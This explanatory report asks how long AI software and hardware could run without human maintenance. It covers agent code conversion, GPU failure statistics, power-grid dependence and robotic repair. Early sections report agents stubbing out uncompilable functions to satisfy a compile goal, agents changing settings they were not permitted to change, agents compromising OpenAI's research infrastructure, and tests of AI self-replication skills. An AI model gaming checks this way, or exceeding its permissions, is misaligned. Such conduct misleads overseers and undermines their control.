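The most detailed public account of agents doing a very large maintenance job concerns Bun. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to convert its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others checked it for faults. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

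He supervised for most of that time, and the agents did not always recover from their mistakes. Early on they overwrote each other's work in the shared code repository, so he had their instructions changed. When he told them to make everything compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, and he had to add a rule against such workarounds. He says he fixed the process that produced bad code rather than correcting the code by hand.

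Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The new code passed all of these checks before it was merged, but the conversion still introduced 19 known faults, which Bun's team later fixed. In one case, a line that worked in test builds disappeared from the version users would run, because the two languages treat similar-looking instructions differently.

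Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in how the conversion is seen. Outsiders can check part of his account. Willison (2026), a software developer, examined his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found a version number for Bun that had not yet been publicly released, which is consistent with Sumner's claim that the tool already uses the Rust version. But the conversion was a single project with unusually clear goals, since the old program defined what the new one should do. It is strong evidence that agents can adapt old code to new surroundings under supervision, but it gives less support to the idea that they could maintain Bun alone for a year.

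OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers a broader range of work, reports that by mid-August agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, while a substantial minority involved none. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figures don't show how many would have failed without help.

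Some of this work is maintenance. OpenAI's staff say agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's research systems, and one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and planning makes up very little of what the agents produce.

### Intent and access

Some decisions stay with people because nobody has written down what the software is for. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one simpler agent's patch closed a security hole in a file-unpacking program by rewriting links inside the unpacked files. The program should have checked the links and left them alone, but neither the crash report nor the tests made this clear. Similarly, when a tax rule changes, somebody has to decide how a company's payroll program should treat an employee whose case the rule doesn't cover.

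Other decisions stay with people because people control the accounts. An agent can't renew a domain name without a way to pay, or restart a server it has no permission to control. An owner could grant these powers, but agents don't reliably stay within their existing permissions. In 448 of the failures that Fu and colleagues recorded, the agent had changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with tighter restrictions. Incidents like this give owners a reason to limit access, even when wider access would let an agent finish more repairs.

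Both limits would matter less in a world without people. A wrong payroll rule would affect no one, and an AI system that controlled its own machines wouldn't need an account with a hosting company. Weak tests and compounding errors would still be problems, because they come from the software itself.

### Copying software is a different skill

An AI system that copies itself to another computer is not maintaining its software, because the copy contains the same faults as the original and relies on the same certificates and outside services. Copies provide fault tolerance, but a bug they share can stop them all.

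In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI system would need to replicate itself. These include obtaining computing power, setting up a working copy and keeping it running. Models at the time succeeded at many of the separate steps but struggled with identity checks and with making copies that lasted. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but noted that they were improving quickly. The results are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

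Even a model that passed every such test would have copied only its software, and the copy would still need a computer that someone else built and maintains.

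## How long would AI hardware run if nobody repaired it?

If everyone abandoned an AI data centre, it would probably stop within days or weeks, because it would lose electricity long before its chips wore out. If power and cooling continued, most of the chips would probably still work after five years, but a job that needs thousands of them at once would have had problems within weeks.

Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. A typical AI server holds eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory, drives, network cards, power supplies and cooling equipment.

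### How the parts wear out

The wires inside a chip are so thin that the current gradually displaces their metal. Moving electrons push atoms along the wire, a process called electromigration, until a gap opens or the displaced metal touches a neighbouring wire. Engineers estimate the mean time to failure with Black's equation:

MTTF = A × J⁻ⁿ × exp(E / kT)

Here J is the current density, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, while A, n and E depend on the metal and how the manufacturer laid it down. Even a small rise in temperature can greatly shorten a wire's life. If E is 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper wiring, a wire at 80°C lasts less than half as long as one at 70°C. Designers leave a safety margin, but a badly cooled chip uses it up early.

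A chip and its circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, so repeated heating and cooling strains the solder joints between them until one cracks. As a rule of thumb, doubling the temperature swing cuts the number of cycles a joint survives to about a quarter, so steady work is easier on a server than constant stopping and starting. Heating and cooling can also damage connectors. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) recorded 31 errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, in which a server lost contact with one of its GPUs. They say the usual hardware causes are a loose connection or contacts damaged by heating and cooling.

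GPU memory can fail temporarily or for good. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, list heat, cosmic rays, defects and wear as likely causes. A cosmic ray may flip a single bit without lasting damage, and the GPU corrects such errors itself. For more serious faults, recent Nvidia GPUs can replace up to 512 bad rows of memory with spare ones. On Delta, this and a related mechanism kept the GPU usable after about 71% of the errors that affected two bits at once. But some GPUs had already run out of spare rows in the part of the memory that needed them.

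Solid-state drives store data as electric charge behind a thin insulating layer. Every erasure damages the layer slightly, so a drive can take only a limited number of writes. A drive that holds a finished model and mostly reads it will wear slowly. The charge also leaks, so a drive left without power can eventually lose its data.

Much of the data between servers travels through optical fibre. Dust on a connector blocks some of the light, and lasers dim with age. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail each month, or about 0.7% a year. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) calculates that building spare lasers into an array lowers its failure rate, though somebody must still service or replace the optical unit if the device itself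 fails.

Some links and chips slow down without failing outright. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) calls these "gray failures" and gives overheating and decaying optical links as causes. They are hard to detect because they often don't trigger an alarm.

The bearings in fans and pumps wear and lose lubricant. Liquid cooling also needs intact seals and treated water. When cooling stops, GPUs slow down and then switch themselves off, often within minutes. One cooling loop may serve hundreds of servers, so a failed pump can stop far more computing than a failed chip, unless a spare takes over.

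### What interrupts a large training job

Training sets a model's numbers by running enormous amounts of data through it. It provides the best public record of hardware failures because a single faulty GPU can stop the whole job.

The most detailed recent figures come from Meta. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about nine interruptions a day, or one every two and a half hours. Because of automatic restarts, the job still spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training.

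| Cause of interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe connections | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts while GPUs exchange data | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bug | 48 | 7.1% |
| Host maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Fault in the core of the operating system | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboot | 38 | 5.6% |
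| Numerical error or silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switch or cable | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drive | 30 | 4.4% |
| GPU on-chip memory | 8 | 1.2% |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.0% |
| Main memory | 2 | 0.3% |
| Cooling | 2 | 0.3% |
| GPU thermal contact or sensor | 1 | 0.2% |

Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware. The rows that clearly describe hardware faults, including silent data corruption, total only about 65%, so the 78% must include some ambiguous rows, such as timeouts or host maintenance.

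These figures come from a cluster that people maintain. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions, presumably because technicians service the equipment before it breaks, so the table is a poor guide to how long pumps would last without maintenance. Many of the drive failures happened because a bug in the drives' built-in software stopped them from accepting new data, not because the drives wore out.

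The main causes of failure also change over time. Faulty GPUs accounted for 30% of failures when Meta trained its earlier model Llama 3.1, according to *Morphlux* (2025). In the newer job, faulty GPU computation accounted for 7.4%, after Meta fixed specific faults and isolated malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively.

### A failure every 18 minutes?

Salpekar and colleagues expect a system with 100,000 GPUs to have a failure every 18 minutes. In ordinary training, every GPU then has to stop and reload the last saved copy of the model, which takes about ten minutes. That leaves about eight useful minutes out of every 18, or 44%.

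Their fault-tolerant method divides the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192. Each group trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the groups combine their results after every step, which takes about 20 seconds. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. The other 11 keep training while software finds a replacement GPU, restarts the broken group and copies the current model from the healthy groups. On its first step back, the group contributes zeros to the combined result, so it catches up without having done that step's work.

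The team tested this once at full scale, by deliberately killing one group in a job on 98,000 GPUs. The failure and the group's return stalled the whole job for about three minutes in total. Assuming that repairing the group takes ten minutes, the useful share of each 18-minute cycle is

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

because all 12 groups work for eight minutes and 11 of them work for another seven. (The published formula has 11/18 where 11/12 belongs, which would give 68%.) The 80% is therefore a calculation from one short test. Smaller experiments with 256 GPUs found no significant harm to the finished model.

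The 18-minute figure implies a higher failure rate than Meta recorded on the smaller job, which used 32,000 GPUs. One failure every 18 minutes is 80 a day among 12,288 servers, or 6.5 a day per 1,000 servers, nearly three times the smaller job's 2.3. At the lower rate, the larger cluster would have a failure about every 51 minutes.

Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they describe the figure as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. A likely source is the older study by Kokolis and colleagues, who measured 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day in one Meta research cluster and 2.34 in another, both built with Nvidia's A100 GPU. Applying the 6.50 rate to 12,288 servers gives almost exactly one failure every 18 minutes. If the figure came from that study, it reflects the less reliable of two clusters of an older generation. The large cluster, which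 spans four buildings, may also actually fail more often per server.

A single failure rate may be misleading. In the less reliable cluster, the rate moved between about 2.5 and 17.5 within a year as driver bugs and bad network links came and went. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the South Korean software company Lablup, cites another estimate of roughly one failure every 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs.

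The failure rate affects how much the new method helps. With a failure every 51 minutes, ordinary training would already do useful work about 80% of the time, and fault tolerance would raise that to about 93%.

### Isolating a bad server doesn't mend it

When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, Meta's diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of them. Software can then remove that server from the job and put a spare in its place. *Morphlux* describes a similar system at Google, which moves a job away from the whole rack that contains a failed chip. Both systems tolerate faults, but someone still has to replace the broken part.

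Restarting a failed job without fixing the cause can disrupt other jobs. Kokolis and colleagues describe a job on 1,024 GPUs that failed and restarted 35 times, interrupting other jobs 548 times as it reclaimed its machines.

Silent data corruption is harder to deal with, because the hardware produces wrong results without raising an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced the 37 interruptions in this category, which also includes results that aren't valid numbers, to seven servers. Finding the root causes took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers, out of the two trillion in the model, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers worked out which server held those numbers and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

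Meta has since built a test in which a server repeats a short piece of training under identical conditions. The results should match exactly, so a difference means the server is faulty. Software could run this test without people, but it may miss an intermittent fault. In a fleet that answers questions, a server with such a fault could give wrong answers for years.

### Resets and replacements

Most interruptions happen without any part failing permanently. On the supercomputer that Cui and colleagues studied, servers with A100 and similar GPUs had an error every 67 hours of operation on average and took 0.3 hours to return to service. They were therefore available 99.5% of the time, with about seven minutes of downtime a day.

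This good record depended on staff, who had to reset GPUs or reboot servers after many of the errors. If a reboot failed, the server stayed out of use until someone physically replaced the GPU. One control processor inside the GPU stopped responding about once every 82 days per server, and clearing the fault required a reset or reboot. If these errors fell evenly across the servers and nothing rebooted them, half the servers would hang within about eight weeks. Errors tend to concentrate on a few machines, so most servers would last longer. Rebooting is also one of the easier jobs to automate, because software with access to the power controls could do it.

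Permanent damage appears to have been much rarer. Serious two-bit memory errors affected six of the 848 older GPUs over 855 days, mostly during initial testing. One GPU produced 99% of the errors in the largest memory category.

Delta also has 320 newer H100 GPUs, which had far fewer errors in their first months. But they were in use only about 20% of the time, so this may be weak evidence of their durability. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a comparison in which each H100 had memory errors 3.2 times as often as each A100.

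Lablup studied a smaller cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 63 servers. It had 17 failures in 55 days, or about 4.9 per 1,000 servers per day, which is within the range of Meta's clusters. Here, too, the problems were concentrated in a few servers. Three accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a large job, often because operators had set aside a machine they suspected was slow.

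Software on this cluster automatically retried failed jobs after about ten minutes. Only four of 12 series of retries got training going again. One series failed 30 times in a row because repeating the job didn't fix the underlying fault. On another occasion, technicians replaced broken hardware but nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the repaired servers couldn't rejoin the cluster and the retries failed for hours.

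### How fast an unrepaired fleet would shrink

Estimating how long an abandoned fleet would last requires knowing what share of GPUs fail permanently each year, but operators publish little about this. Kokolis and colleagues, for example, report that staff swapped GPUs about three times as often in one of two clusters as in the other, but they don't give the rate for either.

The available data allow a rough range:

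- Delta's six GPUs with serious memory errors amount to about 0.3% a year. This counts only one kind of fault, on GPUs that were in use about half the time.
- Meta's table contains 214 interruptions caused by GPU memory, computation or thermal contact. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, the table covers about 72 days. If every one of the 214 had meant a different dead GPU, the loss would be about 3.3% a year.
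- Training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs produced 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If faulty GPUs caused 30% of them and each was beyond repair, the loss would be about 5% a year.

A cluster simulation in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) leads to a more pessimistic figure. It used the Llama 3 failure rate and assumed that 78% of failures were hardware faults that took three to five days to fix. If each fault disabled one GPU, about 13% of the GPUs would need attention every year, though some of the faults would be in cables or other replaceable parts.

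A permanent loss of 3% a year is a reasonable working guess. The table applies the survival formula to that rate, a lower one and a higher one. A server counts as intact if all eight of its GPUs still work.

| Years without repair | GPUs working, 1% loss | GPUs working, 3% loss | GPUs working, 5% loss | Servers intact, 1% loss | Servers intact, 3% loss | Servers intact, 5% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
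| 1 | 99% | 97% | 95% | 92% | 79% | 67% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 78% | 67% | 30% | 14% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 61% | 45% | 9% | 2% |
| 20 | 82% | 55% | 37% | 20% | 1% | under 0.1% |

If 3% of GPUs failed each year, three-quarters would still work after ten years, but only one in 11 eight-GPU servers would be intact. The exact failure rate therefore matters less than whether a server can still do useful work with seven good GPUs. *Oobleck* (2025) applies the same idea of working around faults inside the chip. Today's AI chips generally need replacing after their first fault. If a faulty chip could keep working at half its speed, a data centre would have to buy half as many replacements.

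The table leaves out drives, power supplies and fans, and assumes that GPUs don't become more likely to fail as they age. The later rows are therefore upper limits for each assumed failure rate. Nvidia began selling the A100 in 2020, so nobody has run one for ten years yet.

The server lifetimes that companies assume in their accounts are only a rough guide to how long a GPU can physically last, because they mostly reflect when a newer chip becomes a better buy. From January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its own figure to five and a half. Titan, a US supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that closed in 2019, provides more direct evidence. Its operators had to rework the GPUs three times in about six years, twice because of their mechanical assembly and once because of their circuit boards. Without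 that work, Titan would have lost working GPUs much faster than a constant failure rate suggests.

### Training stops early, answering can continue

A training job can stop while nearly all of its hardware still works. Lablup's job needed 60 of the cluster's 63 servers at once. If 3% of GPUs failed each year and a single failed GPU made its server unusable for the job, the cluster would lose its fourth server after a little over three months, leaving too few for the job to start. The job would then need new settings to run on fewer servers.

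Large jobs are even more sensitive to failures because they run on tightly connected groups of GPUs. In Arfeen and colleagues' simulation of a 32,000-GPU cluster, one dead GPU disabled its whole group of 64, so about 6% of the cluster became unusable when only 0.1% of the GPUs were dead. An unrepaired fleet losing 3% of its GPUs a year would reach that point in 12 days. The team's solution lets a damaged group continue with, for example, 62 of its 64 GPUs and gives it less work.

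Answering questions is less demanding because each server, or small set of servers, can hold a complete copy of the model. If one fails, software can send new questions to the others. A fleet of 4,096 servers that lost 3% of its GPUs a year would still have about 1,200 intact servers after five years and 370 after ten.

How long a model could keep running also depends on its size. Some newer racks connect 72 GPUs, and a model spread across all of them needs every one to work. If 3% of GPUs failed each year, only about 12% of these racks would still have all 72 working after a year. A smaller model that fits on one server or one GPU would last much longer in the same building.

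### Power would fail first

Everything so far assumes a steady supply of electricity. When the grid fails, a data centre's batteries usually power it for a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Fuel stored on site typically lasts one to three days, after which somebody has to deliver more. Switching off most of the servers could make the fuel last perhaps a few weeks.

Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run without staff, so the estimates here are guesses based on how each type of power station gets its fuel and how much of its operation is automatic.

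Coal-fired power stations would probably stop first. Workers use heavy machinery to move coal from the stockpile towards the boilers, and the bunkers that feed the boilers hold roughly a day's supply or less. Gas-fired stations receive their fuel by pipeline, so some might run for days or weeks, until a sensor shut down the turbine with nobody there to restart it. They also depend on compressors along the pipeline, some of which use electricity from the grid.

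A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months or more without refuelling, but its safety systems shut it down if a reading goes outside a narrow range, and operators then have to restart it. Such a shutdown might happen within days. Hydroelectric stations would probably last longest among the large plants, because water keeps arriving and many smaller stations already run with nobody on site. One might run for months or even years before debris blocked the intake or a bearing failed.

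Wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel either, but most synchronize with the grid and disconnect when it goes down.

A grid can collapse while many of its power stations are in working order, because supply and demand have to match from second to second. If several large stations stop, automatic protection disconnects customers to restore the balance, and if that isn't enough, the remaining stations disconnect to avoid damage. On 28 April 2025 the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. Engineers worked into the early hours of the next day to restore it, and without them it would probably have stayed down.

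A typical grid would therefore probably fail between a day and a few weeks after its staff left. Regions that rely mainly on hydroelectric power might keep their power for longer.

A data centre with its own dam, or with solar panels, batteries and equipment that can set its own timing, could avoid this problem, and its power supply could last about as long as its chips. Solar panels lose only about 0.5% of their output a year, but batteries and the electronics that convert the current often need replacing after 10 to 15 years.

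### A timeline without repair

The table assumes that everyone leaves a data centre with 32,000 GPUs on the same day, and that its software can restart jobs and reboot servers. The first three rows also assume an ordinary grid connection. The rest apply only to a site that has its own long-lasting power supply and permanently loses 3% of its GPUs a year.

| Time since departure | What happens | Basis |
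|---|---|---|
| First hours | A large training job stops about every two and a half hours and restarts on spare servers. | Measured at Meta |
| First day or two | Coal stations use up the fuel in their bunkers. | Guess |
| One day to a few weeks | The grid collapses. Batteries last minutes and generators one to three days, and then the site goes dark. | Guess for the grid, typical design figures for the backup |
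| Two weeks, with own power | A reserve of spare servers equal to 1% of the fleet runs out. | Calculated from the assumed loss |
| One year, with own power | About 97% of GPUs work and 79% of servers are intact. | Calculated from the assumed loss |
| Five years, with own power | Up to 86% of GPUs work and 30% of servers are intact. Fans, pumps and drives are wearing out. | Calculated for GPUs, guess for the rest |
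| Ten years, with own power | At most 74% of GPUs work. Cooling has probably failed in large parts of the site. | Upper limit for GPUs, guess for cooling |

Cooling is the biggest uncertainty in the later rows. If each server has its own fans and outside air carries the heat away, servers would shut down a few at a time. If a few shared pumps cool the whole building, thousands of working GPUs could shut down on the same afternoon because of a failed part that a technician could replace in an hour.

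## Can a data centre be kept running without technicians?

A data centre could run without technicians if robots did their work, or if the builders made the equipment to last for years without anyone touching it. Robots can now do a few specific repairs, mostly with a person supervising. Sealed or unreachable computers have run for years, and in one case for decades, but they lose working parts over time and cannot replace them.

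### Five levels of automation

In most data centres, software detects a hardware fault and opens a ticket with the part's location, and a technician goes to fix it. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024, *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*) report that this usually takes days, or hours if the repair is urgent. The team, from Microsoft Research, wants to build a "self-maintaining system", in which software directs robots to service and repair the hardware. The software would choose when to do each repair and could first move work away from nearby equipment.

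The team described the steps towards this by adapting the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The last column of the table applies the adapted levels to cleaning a dirty network cable.

| Level | Who does the work | Cleaning a cable |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Technicians do everything by hand. | A technician cleans the cable with hand tools. |
| 1: operator assistance | Technicians operate machines that help them. | A technician plugs the cable into a cleaning machine. |
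| 2: partial automation | Machines do specialised tasks under supervision or by remote control. | A robot arm brings the cable to the cleaning machine while a person watches. |
| 3: high automation | Machines complete whole tasks with limited supervision. | Software sends the arm, and a person steps in only if the cleaning fails. |
| 4: full automation | Machines do every repair in the data centre without supervision. | Nobody needs to enter the hall, for this or any other repair. |

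A robot that does one kind of repair without human help is at Level 3. Level 4 requires robots that can do every kind of repair, including rare repairs that nobody has planned for. People could still oversee a Level 4 data centre from elsewhere on the site, and trucks would still have to deliver parts.

Hong and colleagues place their experiments between Levels 2 and 3, and say that a fully self-maintaining data centre is many years away. They also expect Levels 3 and 4 to be easier once Level 2 works, but experience with cars suggests otherwise. Cars that steer and brake under supervision have been on sale for about a decade, and most of them still need an attentive driver.

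The team hopes that robots will cut repair times from days to minutes. Faster repairs would make little difference for machines that work independently of each other, because two-day repairs already kept 99.95% of the hypothetical fleet in service. Speed matters more in an AI cluster, where one broken link can idle many GPUs. In a data centre that people have left, a slow robot would be nearly as good as a fast one, because the alternative is no repair.

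### Repairing a network link

Microsoft's team started with the network because links fail often and spare links are expensive. A long link is an optical fibre cable with a transceiver at each end. The transceiver is a small module that plugs into a switch or a server's network card and turns electrical signals into light and back.

When a link fails or keeps dropping data, technicians usually don't know why. They try the easiest remedy and move on to the next if the fault returns:

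1. **Reseat the transceiver.** The technician pulls it out, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in. This restarts the transceiver completely and can improve an electrical contact that has corroded. It works surprisingly often.
2. **Clean the transceiver and the end of the cable.** Dirt may disrupt the link only at certain temperatures or when something vibrates. A fast link may use eight or more fibres in one cable, and the technician has to inspect each of them.
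3. **Replace the transceivers, and then the cable.** A new cable usually has to run through the channels beside and above the racks, and its ends need cleaning too.
4. **Replace the network card, or the switch or one of its circuit boards.**

The team has built robots for the first two steps. One is an arm that uses cameras to find the right socket. Its thin gripper slides between the cables, gently pushes them apart and takes hold of the transceiver's pull tab. The gripper has to be gentle because moving a cable can interrupt the data in it. Technicians cause faults this way when they reach past healthy cables to get to a broken one.

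The other robot is a cleaning unit. The arm or a technician plugs in a transceiver with its cable attached. The unit separates the two and photographs the end of each fibre. It uses wet and dry methods to clean whatever fails inspection, then checks again and puts the parts back together. The operation takes a few minutes. The unit inspects eight fibres in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person can.

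If the cleaning unit can't confirm that the parts are clean, it requests help from a person. Later versions could carry spare transceivers and swap out a faulty one, which would cover part of the third step. The team is not working on laying new cables for now, and none of the robots it describes can replace a switch. Hong and colleagues don't report how often their robots complete a repair, so it isn't clear how many requests for help a large network would produce.

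Even if these robots worked perfectly, technicians would still have to fix most hardware faults. In the 32,000-GPU job at Meta that Salpekar and colleagues described in 2026, for example, GPU high-bandwidth memory caused 155 interruptions, while network switches and cables caused 36. To replace a GPU, a robot would have to open the server and, in many AI servers, disconnect the liquid cooling.

Robots could, however, do more preventive maintenance than people do now. Data centres carry out little of it on hardware because it takes up technicians' time and technicians sometimes break things. If several links on one switch had recovered after being reseated, a robot could reseat the others during a quiet period, before they failed.

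### Small robots instead of humanoids

Data centres were built with human technicians in mind, but Hong and colleagues argue that people aren't well suited to the work, so a robot with a human shape isn't the obvious replacement. The tallest racks are about 2.3 metres high, and lifting heavy equipment out above head height is hard even for a skilled technician. Cables are packed so tightly that it can be easier to pull a transceiver out by its cable than to reach it with a finger.

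The team prefers many small robots that share common parts, some fixed to a rack and others moving along a row. These are cheaper than one large robot and easier to repair, and an operator can install a few at a time. The team also wants to avoid simply turning data centre technicians into robot technicians.

However, small robots need predictable equipment. Large data centres contain dozens of transceiver designs. The connectors are standard, but the end that a person grips varies in shape, colour and stiffness. Some cable ends are cut at an eight-degree angle and others are flat. The team says its biggest difficulty is this variety, along with the dense cabling, and argues that manufacturers should redesign the hardware to suit robots.

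*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* reaches a similar conclusion about computing in space. Its author, Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assigns repetitive swaps to specialised machines but keeps a few general-purpose robots for unexpected problems. He sees a case for humanoid robots only where they must service equipment made for human hands. Most existing data centres are full of such equipment, so humanoids may have a larger role there than in a building designed for robots.

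### Trials at Meta

The best-documented trials of robot technicians in working data centres are Meta's. WIRED described them in August 2026, drawing on interviews with current and former employees. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises WIRED's findings.

Meta has been testing two robots from Watney Robotics at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Each has two arms and is learning to swap network cables. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that switches servers off and on again. In New Albany, Ohio, machines from ABB reseat components. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes a machine at the Ohio campus that does this kind of work with an arm on a rolling scissor lift. The simplest device is a mechanical finger that presses the power button on small computers such as the Mac Mini.

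The cabling robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision, which puts them at about Level 2 on Microsoft's scale. Older robots that track inventory already operate at several sites, but they struggle with corners and with cables in their way. Their greyscale cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Workers complain about the time the robots spend recharging and have to move some of them between buildings by hand.

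Some of these faults look easy to fix. A colour camera is cheap, and a robot on a powered rail wouldn't need to recharge or steer round corners. Cabling is harder. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the intensive cabling needed for Nvidia's GB300 systems, which run large AI models. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

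One Meta worker told WIRED that a cable-swapping system, if successful, could eventually remove up to 80% of the workload in some roles. TechRadar reported this as 80% of technicians, which is a much larger claim.

Meta is meanwhile paying to train more people. Axios' *Meta launches $115 million data center job guarantee* (2026) describes a free programme for fibre technicians, electricians, plumbers and other tradespeople that guarantees graduates a job. Much of the demand for these workers comes from building new data centres, so the programme is weak evidence of how many people will maintain them in ten years. But it suggests that Meta isn't counting on robots to fill these jobs soon.

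Microsoft wants robots to do more than repair networks. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* describes robots that would handle hardware from rack assembly to removal, and lists a May 2025 paper on handling transceivers among cluttered cables. The page sets out goals but doesn't report robots maintaining a whole hall.

### A sealed data centre under the sea

In June 2018 Microsoft's Project Natick lowered a steel cylinder containing 864 servers onto the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, about 35 metres down. Dry nitrogen replaced the air inside, seawater carried away the heat, and a cable from the shore supplied power and a network connection. Nobody could open the cylinder until Microsoft raised it in July 2020.

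A matching group of servers ran on land for comparison. Microsoft later reported that six of the 855 sealed servers under the sea (0.7%) failed in just over 25 months, compared with eight of the 135 on land (5.9%). The land servers therefore failed about eight times as often. Because the counts are small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about three to more than 20, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

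The team suspected two causes. Nitrogen doesn't corrode metal as oxygen does, and nobody was there to bump the equipment. The second explanation fits what Microsoft's robotics team later wrote about technicians disturbing nearby cables. But the experiment couldn't separate the two, and the sea also kept the temperature steadier than on land.

The undersea servers failed at a rate of about 0.3% a year. At that rate, about 97% would still work after ten years. That figure is optimistic, because the two-year trial was too short for most wear to appear. The servers were also Microsoft's standard machines of the time, which ran cooler than today's AI servers.

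Natick's results are encouraging about whether servers could outlast their maintainers, but the project did not test whether the power supply could do the same, because its electricity came from the shore. People on land could also still manage the software. The six failed servers stayed broken. For later versions, Microsoft planned to postpone maintenance and do it all at once, by raising each cylinder after about five years, filling it with new computers and sinking it again. Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had ended the project.

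### Voyager and repairs by radio

NASA's two Voyager probes have run much longer without a visit from a technician. They left Earth in 1977, and both were still sending back data 48 years later.

The designers expected parts to fail and gave each Voyager probe a spare for most of its essential equipment, including its three kinds of computer and its radio receiver. Software on board can switch to a spare without waiting for instructions, but this doesn't always help. In April 1978, after controllers had sent Voyager 2 no commands for a week, its software treated the main receiver as broken and switched to the backup, which had a faulty tuning circuit. The software later switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed permanently. Voyager 2 has relied on the faulty backup ever since, and engineers have to calculate which frequency it can receive each time they send a command.

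Other failures needed people to rewrite the software. In November 2023 Voyager 1 began to send meaningless data. Engineers traced the problem to a chip that held about 3% of the memory in the computer that packages data for transmission. The computer's spare had failed in the early 1980s and nobody could replace the chip, so the engineers had to move the code it held. No other free space was large enough, so they split the code, stored the pieces in different places and changed the program so that they still worked together. They sent the first changes on 18 April 2024 and learned two days later that these had worked.

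In 2025 engineers restarted a set of thrusters on Voyager 1 that had been out of use since 2004. The thrusters' heaters had lost power, and the engineers guessed correctly that a disturbance in a circuit had flipped a switch which they could flip back.

Software can't restore the power supply. Each probe runs on the heat of decaying plutonium, which halves every 87.7 years. The fraction of the original heat left after t years is

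(1/2)^(t / 87.7)

After 49 years, the plutonium on the Voyager probes gives off 68% of its original heat. The devices that turn the heat into electricity have also degraded, so each probe's power has fallen to roughly half of the 470 watts it had at launch, and it drops by about four watts each year. NASA has turned off heaters and instruments to save power, and by spring 2025 only three of the ten instruments on each probe were still running.

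Voyager shows that spares and a shrinking workload can keep a computer running for half a century. But the probes are simple machines, with far less memory than a modern watch, and skilled engineers maintained them throughout. If AI agents could do what those engineers did, a distant computer might last as long without people. The agents would have to handle an unfamiliar fault with very little data, and mistakes would have serious consequences. So far, agents have been much less reliable in these conditions than on routine bugs.

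### A megawatt of computing in orbit

No one has built a large data centre that relies on robots for all its repairs, but Turyshev has calculated how much maintenance one would need. His August 2026 study models a group of spacecraft in low Earth orbit that supply one megawatt of power to their computers, enough for roughly 800 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Its failure rates, repair times and replacement dates are design assumptions, and he cautions that the results aren't predictions.

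The computers sit in 200 removable cartridges, each using 5 kilowatts and weighing about 25 kilograms. Ten spacecraft carry 20 cartridges each, and an eleventh waits in reserve. The number of repairs follows from multiplying the quantity of each part by its assumed yearly failure rate. For the cartridges this gives

200 × 0.12 = 24 failures a year

Another 21 failures come from 700 storage modules and 10 from 400 transceivers. Switches, pumps, batteries, valves and other parts bring the total to about 70. The total includes some parts that haven't broken but have reached the end of their safe life.

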